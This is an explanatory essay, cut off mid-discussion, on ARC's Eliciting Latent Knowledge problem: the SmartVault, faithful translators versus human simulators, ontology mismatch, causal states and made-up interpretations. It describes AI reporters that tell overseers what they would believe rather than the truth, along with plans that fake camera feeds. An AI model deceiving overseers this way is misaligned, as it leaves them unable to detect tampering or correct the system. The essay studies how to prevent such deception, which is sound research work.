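# Must a faithful translator of an alien world model exist, and must it be simple?

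## The problem of getting a predictor to say what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, posed the problem under that name in December 2021. ARC still referred to ELK when describing its agenda in a 2025 hiring notice, *Researcher (expression of interest)*.

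A variable is latent for someone who cannot observe it and has to infer it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the planet Neptune as an example. Astronomers had worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it was latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. In ELK the variable is latent for the person who asks, but the AI system may observe it directly or be better at inferring it.

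The difficulty arises because engineers do not specify the concepts that a modern AI system uses. They choose a network with a very large number of adjustable parameters, and a procedure called gradient descent changes the parameters step by step to lower the loss, a measure of the system's errors. The resulting system may forecast extremely well using internal variables that do not correspond simply to any human concept. This is called ontology mismatch. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center identified the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's.

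Some existing tools attempt this kind of mapping. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a way to translate a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between its input and its output, into readable text. Anthropic has also published work on Activation Oracles, models that answer ordinary-language questions about another model's activations. The researchers used one to find the secret word in a model trained to play Taboo by giving hints about the word without stating it. They could check the answer because they already knew the word, but ELK concerns cases where nobody can check it.

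### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report that introduced the problem, explains it with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. The building holds a diamond and has a vast number of sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

The system's predictor is a trained model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. A search procedure runs many action sequences through the predictor. People, or a model trained on people's judgments, rate the forecast videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video looks best.

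A person can follow some of these sequences, but others are far too intricate, and one of those may swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. The forecast video for such a plan looks excellent, so the search would not reject it. The owner could install more cameras, including some that watch the others. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it, because it may stop working once the plans are sophisticated enough and it leaves the owner in a permanent contest with their own security system.

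Their alternative starts from the predictor. Suppose it correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has tampered with it. Its computation must somewhere reflect the tampering, because the tampering determines the picture. In this loose sense the predictor "knows" about the theft. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but one of their informal tests is fairly concrete. Some feature of the computation should reliably track the fact, and that tracking should be part of why the predictor's loss is low.

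The proposal is to add a second output to the network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the reporter answered truthfully, the owner could reject every plan that leads to a "no" without understanding how the theft would have worked.

The reporter also has to be trained, on answers that people trust. People can supply these for simple plans, but for intricate ones they would often be wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine a weak AI system at the controls, whose every action a person can follow and whose occasional tampering is obvious. People label these episodes and the reporter learns from the labels, in the hope that it will still answer truthfully about plans no person can follow. This hope is reasonable because the predictor has already inferred what is happening,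 and reading that off might well be the most natural way to answer.

### Two reporters with the same score

To show how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues have to specify what happens inside the predictor. They choose a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from "robber cuts the cable" to "camera shows static" means that the probability of static depends on whether the robber cuts the cable. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it, and multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of any complete combination of values. It is easy to run the net forwards, drawing each variable's value in turn from the top. Inference runs backwards, from an observation to its likely causes, and can be very hard.

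The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the action sequence, infers a probability distribution over everything else in its net, and outputs the part about the rest of the video. The people who label the training data have their own Bayes net. They see the whole video and the actions, infer the rest, and read the answer from the variables the question is about. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks and real people are much messier than this, but they expect a realistic predictor to use something like inference in a Bayes net among its other methods. Their argument only requires that a predictor could work this way.

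The human net may represent the diamond's location as a single variable, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net may instead have a variable for each point in space, recording what is at that point. Translating between them is easy here, because a reporter can search the points for the diamond and check which human category its coordinates fall under. A reporter that does the equivalent for every human variable, and answers from the result, is a faithful translator (ARC's term is "direct translator"). When the thief has left with the diamond and the camera still shows it, the faithful translator answers that the diamond is gone, because that is what the predictor's variables contain.

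A human simulator ignores nearly all of those variables. It takes from the predictor only the actions and the video, including the forecast part, and answers with what a person who saw them would conclude. Friedl and colleagues prefer the name "evaluation simulator", because something other than a person may mark the answers during training, and a reporter could learn to reproduce the verdicts of any marking process.

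These two reporters give identical answers on the training episodes, because people understood those episodes and what a person would believe matches what really happened. The reporters therefore have the same loss, and it is not obvious which one gradient descent would find. They give different answers only on plans that people cannot follow, which are the plans the owner wanted a reporter for.

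### The same contrast in symbols

Christiano had put the contrast into a compact notation in June 2021, half a year before the report. It is worth learning because it shows exactly where the information goes missing. Write the human's world model as W = (S, P, Ω, O), where:

- S is the set of possible histories of the world. Each history is a full account of events over time, for instance which rigid objects there are and how they move.
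- P is a probability distribution over those histories. It covers how things start out (cars are probably on roads) and how they carry on (most objects roughly obey Newton's laws).
- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos.
- O is the function from S to Ω that gives, for each history, what the camera would show.

The AI system's world model is W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). It shares Ω with the human's, since both deal with the same videos, but everything else may differ. A history in S′ might follow small parts of matter that drift from one object to another, without listing the objects themselves.

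The intended map, c, goes from S′ to S. It takes a history as the AI system represents it and returns the same history as a human would represent it. Let Answer(q, ·) stand for the ordinary meaning of a question q in the human's model, that is, the answer to q given some probability distribution over S. For an observation ω, the two reporters then compute:

Faithful translator: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

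Human simulator: Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The first line means: infer the likely histories in the AI system's model, carry each of them across with c, and answer from the result. In the second line c does not appear at all. The human simulator still amounts to a way of getting from S′ to S, however, and Christiano writes this indirect map as c*:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

One procedure starts from the history s′, generates the video it would produce, and infers which human histories could have produced that video. It outputs a probability distribution over S, whereas c returns a single history.

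Two histories in the AI system's model produce the same video ω. In REAL′, the diamond sits on its pedestal and the camera works. In FAKE′, a thief has taken the diamond and the camera plays a recording of it. The human model has a counterpart for each, REAL and FAKE, because people understand that someone can hack a camera, even if they cannot say how.

The intended map sends REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE. The indirect map begins by computing the video, and after that step nothing is left that could tell the two apart. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the human considers such flawless tampering a thousand times less likely than a safe diamond, and that no other history fits the video. Bayes' rule then gives REAL a probability of 1000/1001, or about 99.9%, whichever history c* started from. In short, c* sends both to REAL. The Alignment Research Center, in its *ELK prize results*, set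 the same pair of worlds side by side:

| History in the AI system's model | Camera shows | Under c: is the diamond there? | Under c*: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL′ | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| FAKE′ | A diamond | No | Yes |

A more suspicious human would not fix this. If P assigned tampering a higher probability, c* would become warier, but equally so for FAKE′ and REAL′. Its output depends on a history only through Ω, so it must treat any two histories that look the same on camera identically.

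### Narrow questions

A reporter could also fail because human concepts are vague and some questions have no right answer. ARC sets those cases aside by considering only narrow questions. A narrow question is about a plain fact, already means something to the person asking, and has an unambiguous answer for anyone who understands what happened. "Is the diamond still in the room?" is narrow if a thief has left with the diamond and put a fake in its place, but not if someone has spent years replacing the diamond's atoms one by one with other carbon atoms.

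Narrowness also limits how much the reporter has to explain. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain have disturbed a neuron. Alice never had any account of such choices beyond chance, so "chance" is an acceptable answer to why he said it. Then she asks him for the capital of France, and he says Paris. She would explain this answer by saying that he learned it at school. If a machine has replaced the relevant part of his brain and produced the word for him, that explanation is false, and a reporter that gives it has failed. So c may discard whatever in S′ has no human counterpart, but it has to get right whatever S can express.

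Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that answers to narrow questions would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. People who can find out whether they are safe, and who have time to think, could leave the harder questions to their future selves. This is a conjecture, and Christiano and colleagues say most readers should care more about a simpler reason to start with narrow questions, which is that they are easier.

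A wrong answer counts against a training method only if the system understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the system knows that it is wrong. ARC leaves the last condition to human judgment. Friedl and colleagues offer a formal definition instead. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if the AI system's own model of the world, given what the system observes, assigns no other value of Y a higher probability. The definition is this simple because they assume that the system's model and the real environment contain the same variables, which rules out ontology mismatch.

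### The builder-breaker game

ARC tests proposed training methods on paper, in a game between a builder and a breaker.

1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a way in which the predictor and the human might work.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.
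5. The builder can object that the breaker's story does not hold together, and can demand more detail in order to find the contradiction.

If the objection succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new method. Either side may leave details vague as long as they could fill them in if asked, as mathematicians do with informal proofs.

The SmartVault story is one such round. The method was to train on episodes that people can judge, the test case was a pair of mismatched Bayes nets, and the bad reporter was the human simulator. Another round came out of a contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran in early 2022. Since the human simulator gives the same answers for REAL′ and FAKE′, several entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The breaker replied with a reporter that uses this state as a source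 of random numbers to pick one of the histories that a human would consider possible given the video. Its answers vary a good deal, but they don't depend on where the diamond is. The contest drew 197 proposals and ARC gave out $274,000, but a proposal could win a prize without solving the problem, as long as it survived the counterexamples already on the list.

The breaker's test case must be coherent and physically possible, but it need not be likely. Abram Demski writes in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that ELK allows any counterexample, however improbable. This is the worst-case standard, and people dispute whether training methods should be held to it. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes the aim behind it as finding methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in an AI system strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. The methods must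 also be competitive. For ELK, Christiano and colleagues take this to mean that training with the reporter may use only a little more computation than training the same system without it, so the builder cannot win by having people study the predictor for a thousand years. A win for the breaker shows that a method can fail, but not how often it would fail with the systems people actually build.

### Three separate claims

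The worry about alien world models combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that the map c may not exist. The second is that labelled data may not distinguish c from rivals such as c*. The third is that c may not stay simple as predictors grow, and may take far more bits to describe than a human simulator.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has mostly assumed that a faithful translator exists. *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked entrants to imagine that the predictor's and the human's Bayes nets both reflect some underlying reality and that a way to map between them exists. Christiano and colleagues concede in a note that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, "or even why we should expect them to exist". Their intuition is that each net predicts well because it somehow corresponds to reality, so a translator could map the predictor's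 variables to reality and then map reality to the human's variables.

In some cases the translator clearly exists. One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while the humans see only how many cells are alive in each large block and think in terms of moving objects. Every such object is a definite pattern of cells, so the translator just has to look for the pattern. But this example doesn't show that a translator exists for every predictor. If there is none, training can't find one, even with flawless labels and no limit on the translator's length. The reporter would still produce answers, but they would not be translations of anything.

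Suppose instead that c exists and that a short program computes it. The training data still contain no trustworthy label for FAKE′, because the person labelling it would see the same video as for REAL′. So c and c* agree on every labelled history. The shortness of c helps to select it only if c is also shorter than the human simulator and the training method favours short programs. An owner whose reporter has passed every available test cannot tell from the score which reporter it is. Friedl and colleagues' result bears only on this claim. They prove that correct feedback during training cannot by itself guarantee an honest system, even in a setting where the two sides share all their variables and there is nothing to translate.

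Even if c were within reach and the owner somehow obtained labels for enough cases like FAKE′ to rule out every human simulator, the faithful translator's length would still be a problem. A human simulator's complexity depends only on the human's model, but Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit on how complicated the faithful translator could become as the predictor's net gets bigger. A very long translator takes a lot of data and computation to find, and a complexity penalty, the usual remedy when data are scarce, would push training away from it. An owner with the resources to train the predictor once might not have enough left to search for a translator of the same size.

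## When a human concept has no counterpart in the model

The claim that a translator exists can be about information, computation or meaning, and it can be false in each sense. Z is the true answer to a question such as whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor's state is whatever the predictor has computed by the time the reporter reads it.

In the information sense, a translator exists if the predictor's state determines Z, meaning that situations with different answers always leave the predictor in different states. This sense ignores how anyone would extract the answer, so even an enormous lookup table would count as a translator.

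The computation sense also requires a procedure that gets from the state to Z with a reasonable amount of computation. Suppose the camera films a long page of text in cipher. If the key is short, usually only one readable message fits the page, so a predictor that stores the page has enough information to determine the message. Working out the message may still be prohibitively difficult, as Christiano and colleagues note about encrypted text.

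In the meaning sense, the result must also be what the person asking had in mind. A procedure could give the right answer in every case anyone has checked and still be answering a different question, such as whether the camera shows a diamond. Without this condition, a translation would exist for any model, because people with enough freedom can make one up.

### ARC's examples of mismatch

The standard example is a person who thinks in rigid bodies and an AI system that models the world as atoms. The atoms determine where the chair is, and grouping them into a chair is manageable, but translating what the person means takes more care. In a variant from Christiano and colleagues, the system describes the world as fundamental fields that change constantly, and someone asks whether this is the same chair they sat on a minute ago. The answer should be yes, because "the same chair" is the person's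 explanation of why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. If someone had replaced the chair with an identical one at 7:05, that explanation would be false. The translator therefore has to find whatever in the system's model explains what the person's concept is supposed to explain. Christiano and colleagues doubt that such a deep physical mismatch will occur, and expect translation to be relatively easy if it does.

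They also imagine a system that makes long-term predictions from alien principles of sociology, without referring to what individual people want or believe. Suppose the SmartVault's owner asks it whether the night guard believes the vault is secure. The system forecasts what the guard will say and do, so its state contains information about the belief to the extent that the belief affects the guard's behaviour. But it may never compute the belief itself. A reporter could infer the belief from the guard's predicted words, but this is close to human simulation and would fail if the guard were a good liar.

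*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a network that predicts a group's behaviour represents the individuals in it. The researchers trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to predict what comes next from the inputs and outputs of simple artificial agents. Each agent is a probabilistic machine that has a hidden memory and reacts to what other agents do. The network could treat the whole group as one system, whose possible configurations multiply with every added agent, or it could estimate each agent's memory separately. For three agents passing messages round a ring, the single system takes up to 728 dimensions, while separate estimates take 24.

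The trained networks followed the economical pattern closely. In a version with two agents, a linear readout recovered the estimate for each agent almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the estimate for one agent with one from a different sequence, and the network's forecasts moved about 98% of the way to those the new estimate implied. So the network was using these estimates, although such editing did not work well for some other processes.

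The individuals were harder to separate when the researchers hid one agent's actions. An ideal predictor's estimates then became entangled, needing about 22 dimensions instead of the 8 needed when everything was visible. I take this as some evidence against a sociology without individuals, but only where the data show what each individual does.

The networks were also small and the data synthetic, and people's beliefs are less exposed than the outputs of these agents.

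Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches that are not differences in level of abstraction. A system's rules for how to think might be tangled up with its beliefs about particular things, or it might reason directly from many correlations with no hierarchy. They also find it plausible that AI systems will use familiar concepts. A messy system that predicts well must still carry a good deal of information, for reasons that can be stated precisely in mathematics. The mess threatens computation and meaning, because nobody can say which part of the system to read or how to check the reading.

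In the miasma example, the human concept is defective. The overseers think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI system knows about viruses. The system lacks no relevant information, but miasma does not exist. Christiano and colleagues would still prefer it to say that miasma was present if ten people fall ill after a party and the overseers can explain such a cluster only by miasma. If a poisoner made the guests ill, they would want the system to say that there was no miasma, because the poisoner produced the same pattern by coincidence. "Miasma" then refers, roughly, to whatever normally causes the pattern. They would not accept this case as a counterexample to a training method, since the overseers' model is too poor to support unambiguous statements.

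### Histories with the same future

A concept can also go missing because a predictor has no use for it. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, consider a process that produces one symbol after another without end, and ask how little of the past a predictor has to remember. The predictor sorts all possible histories into classes, or states, and forecasts from the state alone. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if they give every possible future the same probability:

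P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every future, of any length

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no other set of states predicts better than the causal states, because knowing the causal state is as useful for prediction as knowing the whole history. Among sets that predict equally well, the causal states need the least memory, measured by the entropy of the current state in bits. Any set that predicts as well with as little memory is the same as the causal states, except possibly on histories with probability zero.

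A further lemma covers predictors that are just as accurate but use more memory than necessary. Apart from the same negligible exceptions, each of their states lies inside a single causal state. These predictors may make extra distinctions, but they preserve every distinction that affects the future. So if two histories differ in something people care about, and the difference changes the odds of any later observation, every optimal predictor puts them in different states, however alien its variables. If the difference never changes those odds, the minimal predictor puts both histories in the same state, and the difference can't be recovered from that state.

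This could happen in the SmartVault if a thief set the camera to play a recording permanently. The predictor would then have to keep track of the recording but not the room, because nothing that happened in the room would appear on the video. "Recording on, diamond taken" and "recording on, diamond left behind" lead to the same video, so a minimal predictor has one state for both. A reporter could use that state to determine that the video is false, but not whether the diamond is gone.

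The reporter might instead use the action sequence, which the predictor received as input and which may well determine what happened to the diamond. But then the reporter would have to work out the effects of an intricate plan itself, which is the work the owner wanted the predictor to do. When the reporter has access to the input, the obstacle to translation is the computation required rather than missing information.

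### A diamond that may crack

A small calculation shows how much a predictor gains by tracking a difference that is rarely visible. Suppose half of all episodes involve a real diamond and half a fake, and the predictor's input is enough to tell which. The two look the same on camera, except that a fake has a 1% chance of visibly cracking during the episode and a real diamond never cracks.

The average cost of forecasting a yes-or-no event of probability p, in bits, is its entropy:

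H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A predictor that ignores the difference gives a crack a probability of 0.5% in every episode. A predictor that tracks it gives 1% for fakes and 0% for real diamonds. Their costs per episode are:

Ignoring the difference: H(0.005) ≈ 0.0454 bits

Tracking the difference: ½H(0) + ½H(0.01) ≈ 0.0404 bits

Tracking therefore saves about 0.005 bits. Nearly all of this comes from the one episode in 200 with a crack, where the better predictor had given the crack twice the probability, which is worth one bit. For small chances of cracking, the saving is roughly half the chance:

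| Chance that a fake cracks | Bits saved per episode |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.052 |
| 1% | 0.0050 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 0% | 0 |

Remembering which kind of diamond it is takes one bit of memory in every row. In the bottom row that bit doesn't improve prediction, so the minimal optimal predictor drops it. In the other rows an optimal predictor has to keep it, but a real network has limited capacity and may predict better by using that capacity for something else. Over a million episodes with a 1% chance, the gain in prediction would total about 5,000 bits, which could make the distinction worth learning, depending on how hard it is to learn and what else the network could improve.

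### How closely trained networks fit the theory

Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that the statistics of the process never change and that the predictor has the exact probabilities. Neither assumption holds for a network trained on a finite amount of video. Training also does not reliably produce the predictor with the least memory, so a real network may well keep distinctions it does not need.

The distinctions a predictor needs also depend on how far ahead it forecasts. If two histories give the same odds for the next hundred symbols and differ only afterwards, a predictor of a hundred symbols can merge them without losing accuracy. The SmartVault's predictor forecasts a video of limited length, so it need not distinguish a real diamond from a fake that a jeweller would expose only next year, after the video ends.

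Many networks learn to predict only the next token, a small piece of text or other data, but they may still represent information about later tokens. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) cites an earlier result that transformers which minimise next-token loss must represent the probabilities of the entire sequence of future tokens. Researchers have found the corresponding geometric pattern in the activations of trained networks.

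There is also evidence that models merge distinct states. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested which boards models trained to predict moves in a board game treat as alike when they extrapolate. The models tended to group different boards together if the same moves were legal next, and had often recovered only "enough of" the board to work out those moves. Two such boards can allow different moves later, so this grouping is coarser than the one an ideal long-run predictor would use. But the test measures which boards a model treats as similar, and the full board might still be recoverable from its activations.

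### Whether the predictor knows

ARC's first reply is that a missing variable is no counterexample, because a wrong answer counts as a failure only if the system knows better. Christiano and colleagues describe what a clear case of knowledge looks like:

- The question is unambiguously about some fact Z in the world, on this input and in the relevant training examples.
- The system's answer is very different from the better answer.
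- Z has observable effects, and the human roughly understands them.
- The system understands how people talk about Z, including in hypothetical cases, and would answer correctly where a human could work out Z, if this lowered its loss.
- Z matters to the loss, so the best output would have been different if Z had been different.
- Some feature of the computation reliably tracks Z, and this tracking lowers the loss.
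- On this particular input, the same feature gives the system a significantly lower loss than it would get if its wrong answer were true.

They do not present these conditions as necessary, but an example that meets all of them is compelling evidence against a training method. The fake that never cracks falls far short of meeting them, because it has no observable effects and makes no difference to the loss, and nothing in a minimal predictor tracks it. The fake with a 1% chance of cracking is harder to classify, because a good predictor might track it for a very small improvement in prediction.

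The reply is fair as a rule for judging training methods, since no method can extract what the model doesn't contain. But it leaves the owner without an answer about the diamond. The way the SmartVault chooses plans is somewhat reassuring. If two plans lead to the same forecast video, the search scores them equally, so it doesn't favor the one with the theft, although it doesn't avoid it either.

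### From the predictor to reality and back

In footnote 15 of ARC's report, Christiano and colleagues hope to translate by way of reality, but admit that they cannot say why a translator should exist. Merged histories cause a problem at the first step, from the predictor's variables to reality. "Recording on" corresponds to at least two realities, one with the diamond and one without, so the map c cannot return the single history it was supposed to, and the route leads to two human answers.

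The translator could return probabilities instead, and Christiano has suggested an approach of this kind that goes through the unobserved real world. But a minimal predictor does not contain the probability that the thief took the diamond, so it has to come from somewhere else. If it comes from the human's expectations, the answer is partly a human guess. That guess is still better informed than a human simulator's, because it takes the recording into account.

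In the footnote, ARC also defends going ahead without a general account. To reject a training method, ARC only needs a case where it is clear what the faithful translator should do, and the Game of Life provides one. If someone solved all the clear cases, ARC could look for an unclear one. This makes sense for research that proceeds by finding failures, but it gives no reason to think the unclear cases are rare.

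### Consequences that people can understand

Another reply, from Christiano, is that events we cannot understand are a problem only if they have consequences we can understand. Suppose an AI system's plan involves building tiny machines for which the human model has no variables. The map c discards them, leaving what looks like a world with humans in control, even though the machines could easily overpower everyone. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, but came to think, without much confidence, that it is probably not.

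To corrupt people's thinking, the machines must change something that people can describe. They might slightly bias events in the brain that everyone had considered random, so that people eventually choose to make as many paperclips as possible. People can notice that these supposedly random events systematically favour paperclips without having a concept of the machines. The effect might take decades, and the system might look only a few weeks ahead in detail. But if the system is causing the bias, it must be reasoning in some abstract way about the long run, and people need access to that reasoning more than to the details of the machines. This assumes that people have AI help as capable as whatever threatens them.

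In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues concede that answers to narrow questions cannot distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. In their example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has carefully chosen, and five years later decides to devote their time to making paperclips, though nothing in between looks wrong. They propose comparing this person with the versions of them who would have seen other advertisements. Almost none of those versions want to make paperclips, so the one who does is suspect even if nobody knows how the advertisement worked.

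An AI system would have to predict what would have happened otherwise, which may go beyond ELK. Sometimes the uncorrupted case is also the exception. If most mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, for example, the people breathing normal air would be the exception. Christiano and colleagues would handle this by favouring conditions close to the ones humans are adapted to, which requires more judgment from the system.

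### Where a translator may still be missing

Christiano's reply covers things that matter for their consequences, but people care about some facts for their own sake. For example, ARC wants a reporter to catch a deception in which the figures on camera are automata built to look like humans. Someone who wants their family to be alive would not settle for automata, even if the two would look the same in every future video. Christiano and colleagues observe that such a scene looks normal only because somebody worked hard to make it so. A predictor will often have to track that work to forecast the result, so elaborate deceptions are unlikely to leave no trace in its state. This helps less when the forecast no longer depends on the details, such as when the camera plays a recording.

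The information a predictor can discard depends on what it has to forecast. If its training also included forecasting a jeweller's reports, real and fake diamonds would lead to different observations, and an optimal predictor would have to distinguish them. Besides helping to detect theft, extra sensors can therefore force the predictor to keep a concept it would otherwise drop, provided the difference shows up often enough in training for the network to learn it.

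More sensors do not help in the same way when the state determines the answer but nothing in the predictor computes it. A predictor that uses the concepts of an alien sociology might forecast the night guard's words without any feature that tracks what the guard believes. By ARC's criteria it does not clearly know the answer, so a reporter that gets it wrong is not a clear counterexample. Yet whether the guard believes the vault is secure can be a plain question with a true answer, and the belief may have consequences that everyone understands. To get the answer, the owner would have to run a computation that the predictor never did. The theory of causal states does not limit how long that computation could take, because it measures memory, not computing time.

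## Translations that can be made up for any model

Translation can also fail because there are too many possible translators. For almost any two models with enough states, some function maps one to the other, and most of these functions have nothing to do with what the models are about. If a translation only has to make the human's sentences true, someone can nearly always make one up.

### Truth under some interpretation

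In logic, an interpretation assigns an object to each name in a language and a set of objects to each predicate. A sentence is true in the model-theoretic sense if it holds under the chosen interpretation. In this sense, "The diamond is on the pedestal" can be true of a box of eggs if "diamond" names one egg, "pedestal" names another, and "is on" means "is to the left of".

One critic of ELK describes training a reporter in terms of logic. The labels are a set of sentences, the predictor's internal state provides the objects, and gradient descent searches for a dictionary that makes the sentences true of that state. The critic objects that this condition is too easy to meet. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and the objects can be anything, provided there are enough of them. So a dictionary might link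 "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs and still make every label true. Someone translating between two human languages can ask speakers of both whether the translation is right, but here only the human side gives feedback.

More labels help somewhat, because they tend to break accidental correlations. But a made-up dictionary will still correctly answer many questions that nobody labelled, because an interpretation that makes a set of sentences true also makes everything that follows logically from them true. The critic also describes a reporter that works out what the teacher would say, then constructs an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes this true. This reporter is formally a translator, but it gives the same answers as a human simulator.

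This complaint rests on an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in the early 1980s. Putnam starts with the intended interpretation of a language and swaps the objects around. Each name now refers to whatever replaced its old object, and each predicate applies to the replacements of the things it used to apply to, so every sentence keeps its truth value. In his example, "a cat is on a mat" stays true although "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees.

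A reporter that used a dictionary like Putnam's would not harm the SmartVault's owner, because it would answer every question correctly. A dictionary is dangerous when it preserves truth only for the sentences people have checked.

### Four states and two maps

A predictor with four states is enough to show the difference. The human model has four matching histories: REAL and FAKE as before, GONE for a theft in front of a working camera, and LOOP for a recording played while the diamond is still there. The faithful translator is c, and m is a made-up map.

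| Predictor's state | Diamond | Camera | Video shows | Under c | Under m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the vault | Live | A diamond | REAL | REAL |
| 2 | Stolen | Live | Empty pedestal | GONE | GONE |
| 3 | In the vault | Playing a recording | A diamond | LOOP | FAKE |
| 4 | Stolen | Playing a recording | A diamond | FAKE | LOOP |

Suppose people can label only episodes that end in state 1 or 2. The two maps agree on every labelled sentence, such as "the diamond is in the vault" for state 1. In states 3 and 4 they give opposite answers about the diamond, and m is wrong both times.

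Adding general rules does not distinguish the maps either. For example, the rule "if the diamond is gone and the video shows one, the camera is playing a recording" is true under c because of state 4 and under m because of state 3. Both maps send each state to a history with the same video, so any rule connecting videos with histories holds under both or neither.

### Maps that respect changes

What m gets wrong is how the states are related. If a thief takes the diamond while the recording is playing, the predictor's state changes from 3 to 4, but under m the diamond seems to come back. Christiano considered ruling out such maps with the condition

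c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

Here t is a change described in ordinary language, such as "suppose the camera had turned a little to the left". The function f applies the change to a history in the human's model, and f′ applies it to a history in the AI system's model. The condition requires that making the change and then translating give the same result as translating and then making the change. Mathematicians say that such a translation commutes with the change.

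With the correct f′, this condition rules out m. It also rules out the human simulator, at least in this example. If the simulator always picks the most likely history, it sends states 1, 3 and 4 to REAL and state 2 to GONE. Suppose a thief takes the diamond in state 3. Translating first gives REAL, which the theft turns into GONE, but making the change first gives state 4, which the simulator translates as REAL.

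The trouble is that nobody has the correct f′. People do not know which alteration of the predictor's activations amounts to taking the diamond. Christiano's idea was to learn f′ along with c, but then training can choose an f′ that suits the wrong map:

| State before the theft | Correct state afterwards | State afterwards that suits m | State afterwards that suits the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
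| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Each of the last two columns satisfies the condition perfectly for its own map, and both are correct for the two states that people can check. The condition can always be satisfied for a reversible map like m by translating into the human's model, making the change there, and translating back. This applies Putnam's shuffle to changes as well as objects.

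"Start a recording" is harder for the simulator to accommodate. In the human's model, it turns REAL into LOOP. The simulator never outputs LOOP, so no choice of f′ works. But if the predictor has spare states, f′ could use one to mark that someone has started a recording, and a slightly altered simulator could check for that state and adjust its answer.

Christiano found the condition appealing but could not get it to work, mainly because it is very hard to learn any transformation of the AI system's histories without using the indirect map c* to carry it over from the human's model.

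### Continuity

Christiano arrived at this condition from a looser idea, that a good map should send similar histories to similar histories. In histories similar to FAKE′, the thief might hack the camera a little differently, or hack it imperfectly so that the picture flickers. The intended map c sends all of these histories close to FAKE. The indirect map c* sends FAKE′ to REAL but sends the flickering version close to FAKE, because a person who saw the flicker would suspect tampering. It therefore sends two similar histories to dissimilar ones.

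In the four-state example, continuity rules out m but not the simulator. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one respect, either the diamond or the camera. States 1 and 3 are neighbours, but m sends them to REAL and FAKE, which differ in both respects. The simulator's translations of neighbours differ in at most one respect. It would violate continuity only if there were a fifth state, next to state 4, in which the recording visibly flickers. Continuity therefore rules out the simulator only if the predictor represents tampering that very nearly works.

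A training method would also need a measure of distance between the predictor's histories. Christiano thought it very brittle to rely on assumptions such as that changing a few bits of a history is a small change. A predictor could store "the diamond is real" as a single bit. Flipping that bit would be a tiny change in the encoding, but it should completely change the faithful translator's answer.

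### Using each model to simulate the other

An older proposal, from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), compares how the two models behave and doesn't use distances. The paper is about an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. When the agent replaces that model with a better one, it has to translate the goal before it can pursue it.

In this setting a model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The translation φ goes from the new model (1) to the old one (0) and may return probabilities. A second map, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, goes back. The method looks for the pair that comes closest to satisfying

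T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ and T₀ˣ ≈ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ for every action x

A₁ ≈ A₀φ and A₀ ≈ A₁φ⁻¹

One should be able to forecast the result of an action in either model by translating into the other, forecasting there, and translating back. Computer scientists call this relation bisimulation. The method measures the errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes using one probability distribution when another is correct.

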